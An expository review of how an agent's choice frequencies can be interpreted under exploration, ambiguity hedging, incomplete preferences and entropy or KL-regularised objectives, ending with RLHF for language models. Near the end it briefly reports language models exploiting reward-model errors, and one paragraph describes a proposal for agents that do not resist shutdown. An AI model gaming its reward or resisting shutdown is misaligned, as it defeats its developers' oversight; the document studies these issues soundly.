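The rise in variability may not come from chance, because a person might be responding consistently to some feature of the payoffs that the researcher's model leaves out. *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions* (Wang and Wilson, 2026) tested this by giving people the same games twice, several minutes apart, without telling them. The 65 participants played about 154 games each, including about 65 repeated pairs. If choices depended only on the displayed payoffs, a person would choose the same way both times. If the choices were random and independent, they would differ between the two games at a predictable rate. The participants' actual rate fell between these two predictions. Wang and Wilson attribute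 at least 14% of the variance in the noise to consistent responses to the payoffs (95% interval 5% to 29%), and at most 86% to chance.

In simulations, Wang and Wilson's method underestimated the standard deviation of the consistent part by about a third, and correcting for this would raise its share to roughly a quarter. Some of the remainder may have causes that differ between repeats, such as where a person was looking. But both parts grew in long games, and by similar proportions. Wang and Wilson suggest that people give the observed rewards less weight when they have more choices ahead, which has the same effect as increasing every source of noise at once. *The dynamics of explore-exploit decisions suggest a threshold mechanism* (2025) instead suggests that older adults explore less at random because of how much evidence they wait for before choosing.

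The task is less dependable as a measure of individuals. *Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks* (Witte, Thalmann and Schulz, 2025) tested 236 people and retested 175 of them six weeks later. Directed exploration appeared in both sessions. The horizon's effect on how closely choices followed value, used as the measure of random exploration, was 0.74 in the first session and −0.07 in the second. Individual scores also agreed poorly between sessions, partly because each score is a difference between two noisy estimates. Reliability was 0.30 for directed exploration and 0.11 for random exploration, where 1 is perfect agreement. The findings are compatible with people exploring more on average when it is useful, but someone's score on one day is weak evidence of whether that person is an explorer.

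### Does uncertainty change the choices?

*Deconstructing the human algorithms for exploration* (Gershman, 2017) describes another way to tell the rules apart. An information bonus should shift choices towards the less certain option, even when both options look equally good. Thompson sampling should make choices less sensitive to the difference in value when total uncertainty is high. A softmax rule with a fixed β predicts neither effect.

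Tomov and colleagues tested both predictions on 31 people in a brain scanner, using Gershman's design. Participants chose between two options, each labelled safe or risky. A safe option paid the same amount throughout a block, while a risky option's payoffs varied around a fixed average. When one option was safe and the other risky, people leaned towards the risky one, as an information bonus predicts. When both were risky, their choices followed value less closely than when both were safe, as Thompson sampling predicts, although this difference alone could easily have been chance (p = 0.07).

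Tomov and colleagues also fitted an equation that combines the rules:

P(A) = Φ(0.166 × V + 0.175 × R + 0.005 × V/T)

V is how much better A looks in points, R is how much more uncertain the person is about A than about B, and T is their total uncertainty. The three terms correspond to ordinary noisy choice, an information bonus and Thompson sampling, and all three weights were reliably above zero. With these weights, a person chooses A 70% of the time if it looks about 3 points better and they are equally uncertain about both options. They also choose A 70% of the time if both look equally good and they are 3 points more uncertain about A, so an observer who ignored uncertainty would mistake this exploration for a preference.

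Ordinary noise is hard to separate from Thompson sampling with this equation, because V and V/T usually rise and fall together. When Witte and colleagues simulated choices and fitted the same kind of model to them, the estimates for the two terms had a correlation of −0.79, so a higher estimate for one tended to come with a lower estimate for the other. In their participants' data, the weight on V was close to zero and nearly all the effect of value went through V/T, almost the reverse of the earlier result. Their task differed in letting some payoffs drift, but the discrepancy is still a reason for caution about both results. In another of their tasks, which had four options with drifting payoffs, people avoided uncertain options.

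People may also seek unfamiliar options for reasons other than learning about payoffs. *Novelty as a drive of human exploration in complex stochastic environments* (2025) compared four models and found that novelty seeking described most participants better than information seeking. The difference matters when an option is new but teaches the agent nothing useful. If the agent chose it, an observer who assumed an information bonus would conclude that the agent expected to learn from it.

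### Exploration or noisy learning?

An agent can seem to explore even when it always takes the option it estimates to be best. If each update after a payoff is slightly inaccurate, the agent's estimates will differ from the observer's, which leave out these errors, so the agent may take an option that the observer calculates to be worse. Findling and colleagues (2019) fitted models with this kind of learning noise to people's choices and attributed most of the apparently exploratory choices to the noise. Activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, a region near the front of the brain, and pupil dilation both predicted how much learning varied from trial to trial.

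If the randomness comes from noisy learning, choosing B 30% of the time doesn't show that the agent has 30% credence that B is better, as with noise in inference, or that it is curious. Thompson sampling makes a fresh draw for every choice, so it should produce shorter runs of B than noisy learning does. An experimenter could also tell the two apart by showing the payoffs of both options after every choice, which would remove any reason to explore but leave learning noisy.

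Learning noise doesn't seem to account for all the variability in choices. In *Adaptive tuning of human learning and choice variability*, people facing more unexpected change learned more precisely but chose more variably.

If learning noise had been the only source of variability in that study, greater precision would have made choices less variable. The inverse temperature in a softmax model can't separate these explanations by itself. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of how people of different ages learn under uncertainty, notes that researchers have traditionally treated this parameter as a measure of exploration, although it may equally reflect decision noise.

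### Learning what an explorer wants

Most methods for inferring goals from behaviour assume that the agent already knows what it likes and occasionally makes mistakes. Chan and colleagues studied agents that are still learning what they like. They simulated learners that chose among four options, each of which paid either 1 or 0 with a fixed probability. An observer started with no opinion about those probabilities and saw the learner's first five choices, but not the payoffs. The table, converted from their logarithmic results, gives the factor by which the five choices raised the probability density that the observer assigned to the true payoff probabilities. A factor below 1 means that the observer's estimate got worse.

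| Learner | Observer knows the learning rule | Observer assumes the learner already knows the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Win-stay, lose-shift | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| Gittins index | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| ε-greedy | 1.6 | 0.8 |
| Information bonus with softmax noise | 1.03 | 0.7 |
| Thompson sampling | 1.02 | 0.8 |

An agent that follows win-stay, lose-shift reveals a lot about the payoffs through its choices, although the rule is a poor way to learn. The agent repeats an option after a payoff of 1 and switches after a 0, so every choice after the first reveals the previous payoff. In the two-option case, suppose A pays off 85% of the time and B 65%. The agent leaves A after 15% of tries and B after 35%, so in the long run it chooses A 70% of the time and B 30%. An observer who knows the rule can recover both payoff rates by counting how often each option follows itself. The agent never gives up B, and it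 never randomises, so all the irregularity in its choices comes from the payoffs.

Mistaking a learner for someone with settled preferences can also stop the learning. Chan and colleagues consider a robot that takes requests from a person but always carries out the person's most frequent request so far. If the person knows what they like and only occasionally makes a mistake, the robot soon corrects for it. But a person who is still learning, and requests whatever has been best so far, may have bad luck the first time they try the better option. The robot then keeps supplying the worse one, and neither of them finds out that the other option is better.

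*Learning from an Exploring Demonstrator* (Guo, Agrawal and colleagues, 2021) shows how much an observer can gain from watching an agent learn. An agent that doesn't yet know A is better than B tries B for a while, and how soon it gives up depends on how much worse B is. The observer couldn't estimate that gap from an agent that already knew A was better and took it 1,000 times. The observer also needs to know the agent's rule for choosing, and the paper analyses two rules that use confidence intervals. For payoffs between 0 and 1, the usual interval extends √(2 ln T / n) either side of an option's average payoff after n tries, where T is the total number of choices.

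Under one rule, successive elimination, the agent alternates between A and B until B's average is lower by twice that amount, and then drops B for good. To produce a 70/30 record over 1,000 choices, it must have tried each option 300 times before dropping B. The gap is then about

2 × √(2 ln 1000 / 300) = 0.43

If the agent had dropped B after only 100 tries of each, the estimate would be 0.74, because a larger gap takes less evidence to detect.

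The other rule is UCB, which keeps returning to B. If the agent last switched from B to A near the end of the same 1,000 choices, the gap must be close to the difference between the two bonuses at that point:

√(2 ln 1000 / 300) − √(2 ln 1000 / 700) = 0.07

So the same totals imply a gap six times larger under elimination than under UCB. An observer who knows the type of rule but not the width of its intervals can still work out the relative sizes of the gaps, for example that one option's gap is twice another's.

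More exploration makes the estimates better. Guo and colleagues prove that the error in estimating an option's payoff can't, in general, shrink faster than one over the square root of the number of tries, and that their methods come close to this limit. An observer who sees only the choices therefore does nearly as well as one who also sees every payoff. The observer learns from the same bad choices that reduce the agent's reward. The worst options remain the hardest to estimate, since the agent soon stops trying them. In a test based on battery-charging data, the method estimated battery lifetimes under 20 charging procedures from the order in which an algorithm had tried them, and the estimates improved as the record grew.

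Early mistakes are informative only if their timing depends on what the agent has seen. Suppose it chooses at random for the first 100 rounds and then commits to whichever option has the higher average. Its choices reveal which option did better but not by how much, because it would have stopped exploring after 100 rounds regardless. Guo and colleagues leave learners that randomise as an open problem, and mention people as an important example. Simulations by Chan and colleagues suggest that this case is difficult, at least with short records. Even when the observer knew that the learner was using Thompson sampling, the learner's first five choices improved the estimate of the payoffs by only 2%.

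## What do choice frequencies reveal if the agent randomises as a hedge?

An agent that doesn't know the odds of winning with A or with B may find each option unsafe on its own, but a mixture of the two acceptable whichever state of the world it is in. If hedging explains a 70/30 split between A and B, the split depends mainly on how much the agent stands to gain in each state, and reveals much less about how likely it thinks each state is.

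### Turning unknown odds into known ones

Daniel Ellsberg described the standard example in 1961. One urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls. Another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown proportion. A person names a colour, draws a ball, and wins a prize if the colours match. Many people would rather bet on the urn with known contents, whichever colour they have to name. No single probability explains this preference. If they prefer the known urn when betting on red, they must think red has less than an even chance in the unknown urn. They must think the same of black, but the two chances must add up to 1. Economists use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty that no single probability describes, and "ambiguity aversion" to mean the dislike of it.

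In the same year, Howard Raiffa pointed out that the person can get known odds from the unknown urn by tossing a fair coin to decide which colour to name. If a fraction r of the balls are red, the chance of winning is ½r + ½(1 − r), which is one half whatever r is. As Saito (2011) explains in *Preference for Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*, Raiffa meant this as a criticism of ambiguity aversion. But it also gives an ambiguity-averse agent a reason to randomise.

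The best-known formal model is maxmin expected utility, which Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed in 1989. The agent has a set C of probability distributions instead of a single one. It works out an option's expected utility under each distribution and values the option at the lowest figure:

value of an option = the minimum, over all π in C, of its expected utility under π

The agent then takes the option or mixture with the highest value.

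Suppose that A pays 3 in state 1, B pays 7 in state 2, and each pays nothing otherwise. If the agent takes A with probability p, then on average it gets

3p in state 1

7(1 − p) in state 2

Suppose A pays 3 in state 1 and nothing in state 2, while B pays 7 in state 2 and nothing in state 1. Choosing A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3 gives an average of 2.1 in either state. Suppose also that the agent thinks the probability of state 1 could be anything from 0.5 to 0.9, and values each option by its lowest expected payoff. Then A is worth 3 × 0.5 = 1.5, B is worth 7 × 0.1 = 0.7, and the mix is worth 2.1.

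A and B have the same expected payoff when state 1 has a probability of 0.7, since 3 × 0.7 = 7 × 0.3.

- If the agent takes A more than 70% of the time, its worst case is the lowest probability it allows for state 1. If that is below 0.7, B has the higher expected payoff in the worst case, so the agent should take B more often.
- If the agent takes A less than 70% of the time, its worst case is the highest probability it allows for state 1. If that is above 0.7, the agent should take A more often.

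The agent mixes 70/30 if its set of probabilities for state 1 has values on both sides of 0.7. If they were all higher, it would always take A, and if they were all lower, it would always take B. An observer who knows the payoffs learns that the set straddles 0.7, but not how wide it is. An agent that is nearly sure the probability is 0.7 would choose the same mix as one that has no idea.

### A hedge against regret

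An agent may instead want to avoid missing out on a large gain. The minimax regret rule, which the statistician L. J. Savage put forward in 1951, measures how far the agent falls short of the best it could have done in each state, and makes the largest shortfall as small as possible. In the example,

regret in state 1 = 3 − 3p

regret in state 2 = 7 − 7(1 − p) = 7p

These are equal at p = 0.3, so the agent takes A 30% of the time and B 70%. The two rules lead to opposite mixes of the same options:

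| Share of A | Payoff in state 1 | Payoff in state 2 | Regret in state 1 | Regret in state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% (maxmin) | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.9 | 4.9 |
| 30% (minimax regret) | 0.9 | 4.9 | 2.1 | 2.1 |

Suppose an observer sees the 70/30 record without knowing the payoffs. If the agent follows maxmin and its range of probabilities for the two states is wide enough, B's prize must be 7/3 of A's. The agent takes B less often because a smaller chance of the larger prize is enough to balance the two states. If it minimises regret instead, A's prize must be 7/3 of B's. An observer who is certain that the agent is hedging, but assumes the wrong one of these rules, will get its preference between the prizes backwards.

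### Does it matter when the coin falls?

Both rules average over the coin's outcomes within each state. But once the coin lands, the agent holds either A or B, and either can pay nothing. Whether the coin is still a hedge depends on when the agent tosses it.

Suppose the agent tosses the coin before the state is settled, and values the mix by the bet it will hold afterwards. With probabilities from 0.5 to 0.9 as before, it has a 70% chance of holding A, worth 1.5, and a 30% chance of holding B, worth 0.7. The average is 0.7 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 1.26, less than the 1.5 it could have by simply taking A. Saito argues that randomising before the state is settled provides a hedge only from the agent's viewpoint before the toss. If the state is already settled but the agent doesn't know what it is, the toss gives the agent known odds in every state, and the mix is worth the full 2.1.

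In *Uncertainty aversion and preference for randomisation*, Eichberger and Kelsey (1996) show that the answer also depends on how a theorist represents the coin. In Anscombe and Aumann's framework, the coin is part of the prize, so each state yields a lottery with known odds, whereas in Savage's, the way the coin lands is part of the state of the world. Eichberger and Kelsey consider agents with non-additive beliefs, so the weights they give to an event and its opposite need not add up to 1. These agents may strictly prefer to randomise in Anscombe and Aumann's framework, but in Savage's they are indifferent unless they prefer one randomising device to another with the same probabilities.

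A hedging agent may also struggle to stick to its plan. If the coin lands on B, the agent holds a bet worth 0.7 and would rather switch to A or toss again. An agent is dynamically consistent if it always carries out its earlier plans. Eichberger, Grant and Kelsey prove in *Randomization and dynamic consistency* that such an agent is indifferent to randomising before the uncertainty is resolved, but may strictly prefer some kinds of randomising afterwards.

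Ke and Zhang (2020) take a middle position in *Randomization and Ambiguity Aversion*. In their model, some of the uncertainty is already settled when the agent moves, and the rest is settled later. For example, the agent may think that one of two ranges for the probability of state 1 already applies, either 0.5 to 0.7 or 0.7 to 0.9, and that the exact figure within the range will depend on what happens after the coin lands. For each range, we can work out the worst case for A and for B separately and average them using the coin's odds. The agent then looks at the less favourable range. A 70/30 mix is still best, but it is worth only 1.68:

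| When the odds are settled | A alone | B alone | 70/30 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the coin lands | 1.5 | 0.7 | 2.10 |
| Partly before, partly after | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.68 |
| After the coin lands | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.26 |

An observer therefore needs to know when the agent thinks the odds are settled. Raiffa's coin helps a person who believes the contents of the urn are fixed, but not someone who suspects the experimenter will change them once the bet is placed.

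### Do ambiguity-averse people want to randomise?

If ambiguity-averse people saw randomising as a hedge, as Raiffa did, they should be keener than others to randomise. Dominiak and Schnedler tested this by measuring both attitudes in the same people. The ambiguity-averse subjects were not keener to randomise, and a fair number seemed to dislike it. Other results are more favourable to hedging. Agranov and Ortoleva describe an experiment by Cettolin and Riedl in which people could take a bet with known odds, an ambiguous bet, or an even gamble between the two, and about half chose the gamble.

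*Randomization advice and ambiguity aversion* (2024) reports that explaining the problem further made people more ambiguity averse, moving their choices towards those that models of ambiguity aversion predict. If people avoided the unknown urn only because they hadn't thought of tossing a coin, the explanation should have made them less ambiguity averse. The paper takes this as support for the view that people find ambiguity-averse behaviour reasonable. So a person's dislike of unknown odds is weak evidence that they are randomising to avoid them.

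### Hedging between one's own utilities

An agent can know all the odds and still be unsure how much it values the outcomes. In 1985, Mark Machina suggested that people may vary their choices because they prefer a mixture of two lotteries to either one. This is impossible under expected utility, where a mixture's value is a weighted average of the two lotteries' values. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2012) developed the idea into a theory in *Deliberately Stochastic*. Their agent considers every distribution of final outcomes it could produce by randomising among its options, and picks the best. It values randomising only for the outcome distributions this makes possible.

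In one version, called Cautious Stochastic Choice, the agent has several utility functions. Under each function, a lottery has a certainty equivalent, which is the guaranteed sum of money that would be just as good as the lottery. The agent values the lottery at the smallest of these sums.

For example, let A pay $50 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, and let B pay $40 with probability 0.9 and $130 otherwise. Suppose the agent has two utility functions. Under the anxious one, dollars count at face value, except that utility falls steeply below $10 and getting nothing is like losing $30. Under the modest one, each dollar above $50 counts as only an eighth of a dollar. The certainty equivalents are then:

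| Utility function | A | B | 70/30 mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anxious | $42 | $49 | $44.10 |
| Modest | $45 | $42 | $44.10 |
| Smaller of the two | $42 | $42 | $44.10 |

The agent values A and B equally, but prefers a 70/30 mix of them to either one. This is the same hedge as before, with utility functions in place of states: B is $7 better under the first function, and A is $3 better under the second. A random utility agent would use one function for each choice, so a 70/30 record would show that it uses the second function 70% of the time. The cautious agent uses both functions for every choice, so its record shows the ratio of the two gaps.

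The two kinds of agent also respond differently when an option is removed. Suppose the menu also includes $43 for sure. The cautious agent ignores this, because the mix of A and B is worth $44.10. If B is then withdrawn, the agent can no longer hedge and always takes the $43. Removing B has cut the share of A from 70% to zero, which violates Regularity, the principle that removing an option never makes the remaining ones less likely to be chosen. Random utility models always satisfy Regularity. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that their model must violate it unless the agent randomises only between options it finds equally good.

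Caution of this kind can't explain all deliberate mixing, because it never gives an agent a strict reason to mix a lottery with a sure amount. Under the utility function that gives the lottery its lowest certainty equivalent, the mixture is worth no more than the better of its two parts. Yet Agranov and Ortoleva found such mixing when they offered people a sure sum or an even chance of $20 or nothing, and let them set the probability of getting each option. On average, participants wanted to randomise for every sure sum between $5.30 and $12.

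Some mixing seems to come from a conflict between different kinds of reasons. In an experiment by Sandroni, Ludwig and Kircher, people could keep €7.50, give themselves and another person €5 each, or toss a coin to decide. About a third chose the coin. When the choice was between money and a mug, both for themselves, only 6% chose the coin.

### Having no settled preference

People may also randomise because they can't rank the options. An agent has incomplete preferences if, for some pair of options, it neither prefers one to the other nor is indifferent between them. Adding a dollar to one option should lead an indifferent agent to choose that option, but an agent that can't rank the two may still choose either.

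*Motivating Mixtures* (Adeney 2026) describes a theory of incomplete preferences in which the agent has several utility functions and prefers one option to another only if every function agrees. The anxious and modest functions disagree about A and B, and they still disagree if each of B's prizes is $1 larger. The theory doesn't predict what the agent will do in such a case. A 70/30 record would then be evidence that neither option is better under all of the agent's utility functions, but we could infer nothing from the 70% itself.

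Elliott Thornley and colleagues use this idea in a proposal for AI agents that don't resist being shut down. They train an agent to choose randomly between shorter and longer courses of action, and interpret this as a lack of preference about when it will be shut down. The inference depends on why the agent's choices vary, because an agent that preferred one length but made mistakes, or that liked a mixture of lengths best, could choose with the same frequencies.

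### Do people vary their answers on purpose?

Experimenters often pay for only one of a person's answers, picked at random. Someone who answers the same question three times, choosing one lottery twice and the other once, has therefore made a two-to-one mixture of the two lotteries. Agranov and Ortoleva (2015), in *Stochastic Choice and Preferences for Randomization*, used this to test whether people mix on purpose. They gave 80 students pairs of lotteries, each with four equally likely prizes in tokens worth 5 cents. For example, one lottery paid 10, 10, 90 or 90 tokens, and the alternative paid 32, 45, 45 or 56. Ten pairs appeared three times each, scattered among other questions. Later, seven of those pairs appeared three times in a row, and the students knew they would.

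When the repetitions were scattered, 90% of students changed their answer at least once. The share was still 71% when the repetitions were consecutive, and those changes are harder to explain as noise. Among the students who varied their answers in the consecutive repetitions and whose explanations two coders classified the same way, 79% said they had done so deliberately. Most of those mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. They also seemed to be carrying out a plan. On questions with no obvious best answer, the median student took 7 seconds to answer the first time and 2 seconds for each repetition, which is about as long as students took to repeat an answer when one lottery was plainly better.

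In a follow-up with stakes ten times higher, 13 of 26 students at the California Institute of Technology varied their answers to a single repeated question. Agranov and Ortoleva also found that varying consecutive answers was weakly correlated (0.22) with the Allais paradox, in which people give extra weight to certainty. The Cautious Stochastic Choice model predicts this link because it attributes both behaviours to having several utility functions.

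The case against noise assumes, as Agranov and Ortoleva state, that a person doesn't experience a new random change in taste or gather new evidence between consecutive repetitions. If the brain evaluates the lotteries afresh each time, ordinary noise can produce different answers a few seconds apart.

Two later experiments repeated the design. In *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, Adamo and Coricelli tracked people's mouse movements, which curve more when a person is torn between options. When the repetitions were scattered, 84% of participants varied their answers, and their movements curved about as much from one repetition to the next. When the repetitions were consecutive, 65% varied, and their movements became much straighter after the first answer, as they would if people were following a plan. But 24% also varied their answers on scattered questions where one lottery was plainly better,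 which is hard to explain as hedging.

*Beyond Noise* (Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli, 2025) tested 109 students on new lotteries. When repetitions of a question were scattered, 34% of answers to easy questions and 38% of answers to hard ones departed from the student's reference choice. When repetitions were consecutive, the figures fell to 20% and 27%. Manghi et al. treat the drop as noise and the remaining departures as deliberate, which relies on the same assumption about consecutive answers. Their students also varied far more on easy questions than Agranov and Ortoleva's students, who almost never did.

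### The case for closeness

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that ordinary inconsistency mostly comes from noise, which matters more when options are close in value. They begin with the original data from Agranov and Ortoleva, who had reported that differences in expected utility explained little once they controlled for whether a question was hard or easy. But the expected values of the lotteries differed by at most 7.25 tokens in the hard questions and by at least 15 in the easy ones, so the hard or easy label already contains most of the information about closeness. Agranov and Ortoleva had picked the hard questions because people in a pilot study answered them slowly and disagreed about them, and both are also signs that options are close in value.

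Alós-Ferrer and colleagues then ran three experiments of their own. All of them included the seven pairs from the original study, and the first two added 30 pairs, most of them intermediate in difficulty. The percentages are shares of cases, not of people:

| Experiment | Participants | Varied answers to scattered repetitions | Chose to randomise when offered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 103 students | 19% | 25%, using a free urn |
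| 2 | 225 people online | Not tested | 4.7% with a free coin, 5.5% when all prizes were halved |
| 3 | 221 people online | 32% | 12% with a free coin, 4.5% when it cost 10p to 50p |

Experiment 1 has the most direct test. Each person answered each of 37 questions four times, with the repeats scattered among other questions. They then chose an urn with four balls, which would pick one lottery with a probability of 0, ¼, ½, ¾ or 1. If people varied their earlier answers to produce a mixture they wanted, someone who chose the ¾ urn should have picked that lottery about three times out of four. People chose a true mixture (¼, ½ or ¾) in 945 cases, and their earlier answers matched it in only 15% of them.

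Even someone who answers at random, with a ¾ chance of picking the first lottery each time, will pick it exactly three times out of four in only 42% of cases. If people had randomised in their chosen proportions, about 40% of the 945 cases would have matched, but only 15% did. In 61% of cases, the person gave the same answer all four times, compared with about 25% expected from random answers in those proportions. So people often like a mixture when someone offers it, but don't create one themselves by varying their answers to scattered repeats of a question.

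Alós-Ferrer and colleagues used 20 other questions to estimate each person's utility function. Across the 37 pairs, when the average gap in expected utility was larger, people answered more consistently (a correlation of 0.71) and were less inclined to choose a mixed urn (0.66). Closeness in expected utility could therefore make inconsistency and deliberate mixing go together even if neither causes the other.

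Experiment 2 was meant to show that closeness in value causes deliberate mixing. Halving all the prizes brings the lotteries closer, and people did choose the coin slightly more often. But smaller prizes also make the decision less important, so people may have been less willing to think about it.

In Experiment 3, people who varied their answers more were not noticeably more likely to use the coin (a correlation of 0.07). When asked afterwards, 84% of those who had noticed the repetitions said they had tried to be consistent. Of the 31 who hadn't tried, 12 described changing their minds and 10 described something like hedging. A quarter of the people in Experiment 3 paid for the coin at least once, compared with 29% in Agranov and Ortoleva's original study, but they didn't do so often. Their low overall use of the coin doesn't conflict with the original result, which counts how many people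 ever paid for it.

Both sides agree that some people randomise on purpose. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues accept the consecutive repetitions as convincing evidence of this, although they point out that announcing the repetitions may have prompted people to vary their choices. None of their own experiments used consecutive repetitions. The two sides still disagree about how much of people's everyday inconsistency is deliberate, and the results from scattered repetitions suggest that only a small part is.

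### Offering people their own mixtures

Adeney tested the preference for mixtures in another way, with 900 people online. Participants first mixed two lotteries in whatever proportions they liked. Later they divided their weight between one of those lotteries and the mixture they had made. Participants who had chosen the mixture because they liked it best should then have put all their weight on it.

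In the group that set the proportions with a slider, only 15% of true mixtures passed this test, even though Adeney counted a weight of 90% as a pass. Random answers would have passed 18% of the time. Some people may not have recognised their own mixture. In a group that Adeney told to expect their own mixture, 24% passed.

Adeney attributes most of the mixing to noise. If that is right, people should lean towards the same original lottery both times, and Adeney counts 76% of the true mixtures in the slider group as consistent with this. That figure supports the noise explanation less than it suggests, because 69% of all true mixtures would have passed even if people had answered the later questions at random. About 40% of the consistent cases began as even splits, which lean towards neither lottery, and in the others any lean in the right direction counted. Participants could also skip a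 question and accept an undisclosed mixture. Those who skipped the first question about a pair still answered the later one 76% of the time, so Adeney finds little evidence of missing preferences. But some people who lacked a preference may not have skipped, since anyone averse to ambiguity had a reason to avoid an undisclosed mixture.

Adeney concludes that someone who wants to help people should offer them the option they choose most often rather than a mixture in the same proportions. This is good advice if the minority choices are mistakes. But it would harm the agent with the anxious and modest utility functions, to whom always receiving A is worth $42 and the 70/30 mixture is worth $44.10.

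## What do choice frequencies reveal if the agent's objective rewards randomness itself?

An agent may choose A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time because its objective gives credit for variety as well as for reward. It then prefers the 70/30 mix to always taking A, even if A is better. An observer can still work out how much better A is, but only if they know exactly what kind of variety the objective rewards.

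### Reward plus entropy

Entropy measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

H = −(sum over actions of p × ln p)

An agent that always takes A has an entropy of 0. The 70/30 agent has an entropy of 0.7 × 0.36 + 0.3 × 1.20 = 0.61, and a fair coin has 0.69, the most that two actions allow. Entropy regularisation adds a multiple of H to the agent's objective. With two actions, the agent picks p, its probability of taking A, to maximise

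p × u_A + (1 − p) × u_B + H/β

If the agent raises p slightly, its expected reward changes at the rate u_A − u_B and its entropy changes at the rate −ln(p / (1 − p)). At the best p, the two effects cancel:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β(u_A − u_B)

This is softmax again, and the same calculation works for any number of actions. A 70/30 record therefore implies that A is better by 0.85/β, as it does when softmax describes errors. But here β measures how little the agent cares about entropy, and taking B is part of the best policy. For example, if A is worth 10, B is worth 8 and β is 0.42, the agent compares these totals:

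| Policy | Expected reward | Entropy bonus | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 70/30 | 9.4 | 1.44 | 10.84 |
| 50/50 | 9 | 1.64 | 10.64 |

The agent gives up 0.6 of expected reward for a bonus worth 1.44.

In a sequence of choices, the agent also collects bonuses later, so it cares about how much variety each action will allow. Let Q(s, a) be the value of taking action a in state s, V(s) the value of being in state s, and γ the discount factor, which is the weight the agent puts on the next step relative to this one. The soft Bellman equation links them:

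Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × (average V of the next state)

V(s) = ln(sum over actions of exp(βQ(s, a))) / β

In the ordinary Bellman equation, V(s) is the largest Q(s, a). The soft version gives a higher value to states with more good options. Suppose action A leads to a room with seven boxes and action B to a room with three. Every box contains the same reward, and the agent may open only one. Without discounting, A's room is worth ln(7)/β more than a single box, and B's room is worth ln(3)/β more. The difference is 0.85/β, so the agent chooses A 70% of the time, even though both rooms offer the same reward. Its choice frequencies reflect the number of boxes, and would change if someone divided one box into two.

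### A training device or a goal?

Pitis lists several practical reasons for adding an entropy bonus in reinforcement learning. The bonus keeps a program exploring instead of settling on A too early. It also makes training smoother, because a small change in the estimated values causes a small change in the policy instead of a sudden switch. Finally, it can make the policy more robust to certain adversarial changes in the problem.

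A designer can want all of this without valuing randomness. Pitis proves that the expected reward, not counting the bonus, never falls as β rises and the bonus gets less weight, so a designer who cares only about reward might use the bonus during training and reduce it later. The 70/30 record of a program trained with a fixed bonus could then be a leftover from training. If training reached its optimum, 0.85/β is the gap between A and B in the designer's reward. Even then, the finished program wouldn't necessarily give up reward to keep its options open in a situation it never met in training.

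### Departing from a reference policy

A designer may want the agent to stay close to a particular policy instead of spreading its choices evenly. The objective then includes a cost for departing from a reference policy, which takes each action with some probability p₀. The usual measure of departure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

KL = sum over actions of p × ln(p / p₀)

The agent maximises its expected reward minus KL/β. The best policy multiplies each reference probability by exp(β × reward) and rescales the results to add up to 1. For two actions,

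β(u_A − u_B) = ln(p_A / p_B) − ln(p₀_A / p₀_B)

If the reference is 50/50, the last term is zero and the objective is equivalent to an entropy bonus. Other references give very different readings of the same record:

| Reference (A/B) | What 70/30 implies |
|---|---|
| 50/50 | A is better by 0.85/β |
| 70/30 | A and B are equally good |
| 90/10 | B is better by 1.35/β |

An agent with the third reference takes A more than twice as often as B, even though B has the higher reward. The frequencies alone don't show which action has the higher reward, because they depend on both the reward and the reference.

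Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022) point out in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* that this is the formula for updating a belief. The reference policy serves as the prior and exp(β × reward) as the evidence. In the third case, the prior odds are 9 to 1 for A and the evidence favours B by a factor of 3.86, so the updated odds are 7 to 3 for A.

### Language models

This calculation applies to many language models. A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt, so it is a stochastic policy whose actions are whole responses. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers train a reward model to predict which responses people prefer, then adjust the language model to score well on it, with a penalty for departing from the model they started with. Papers on language models usually write the weight of this penalty as β,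 but in the notation used here it is 1/β.

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that without the penalty, the language model may exploit errors in the reward model. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the starting model contains useful knowledge of what a fluent, reasonable response looks like, and that the reward model is most reliable for responses similar to those it learned from. However, *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026) found similar exploitation of the reward with no penalty and with each of the four penalty weights it tested.

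Korbak and colleagues give another reason for the penalty. If one response has the highest reward, a model that maximises reward alone should give only that response, even with a perfect reward model and perfect exploration. Developers usually don't want this, because a model that keeps its range of responses can also express uncertainty.

Suppose A and B are equally good answers, both correct, and the starting model gives A 70% of the time and B 30%. With any positive penalty, the best policy keeps this 7 to 3 ratio. Without a penalty, every mixture of A and B is equally good, so the objective doesn't determine the frequencies. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) finds in a theoretical analysis that training without the penalty collapses to the valid strategies with the highest initial probability, which here means always giving A. A model that always gives A may therefore have received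 the same reward for B.

To infer the reward from a tuned model, we need to compare that model with the one it started from. Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, do this by training a network to pick out the tuned model's response from a group in which the rest come from the starting model. The network's scores estimate the reward, up to a constant for each prompt. In their tests, these estimates correlated with the true reward at 0.89 or higher. New models trained on the estimated reward performed about as well as the original tuned models, winning 48% to 52% of their comparisons. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that several rewards can produce the same policy, and aim only for one that explains the change in behaviour.

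The ratio between the two models' probabilities can carry information that the tuned model's responses don't show. In *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to prefer valid round trips through a network, which visit every point exactly once, over invalid ones. When they used the logarithm of the ratio as a reward, it ranked 99.3% of new pairs correctly, yet the model could not produce any valid trips. Both results are possible because a response can become a thousand times more likely, rising from one in a billion to one in a million, and still almost never appear. Razin and colleagues also found that these ratios depend heavily on a response's exact wording, and often rank responses less accurately after paraphrasing or translation. A difference between two ratios may therefore reflect wording rather than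 anything developers meant to reward.

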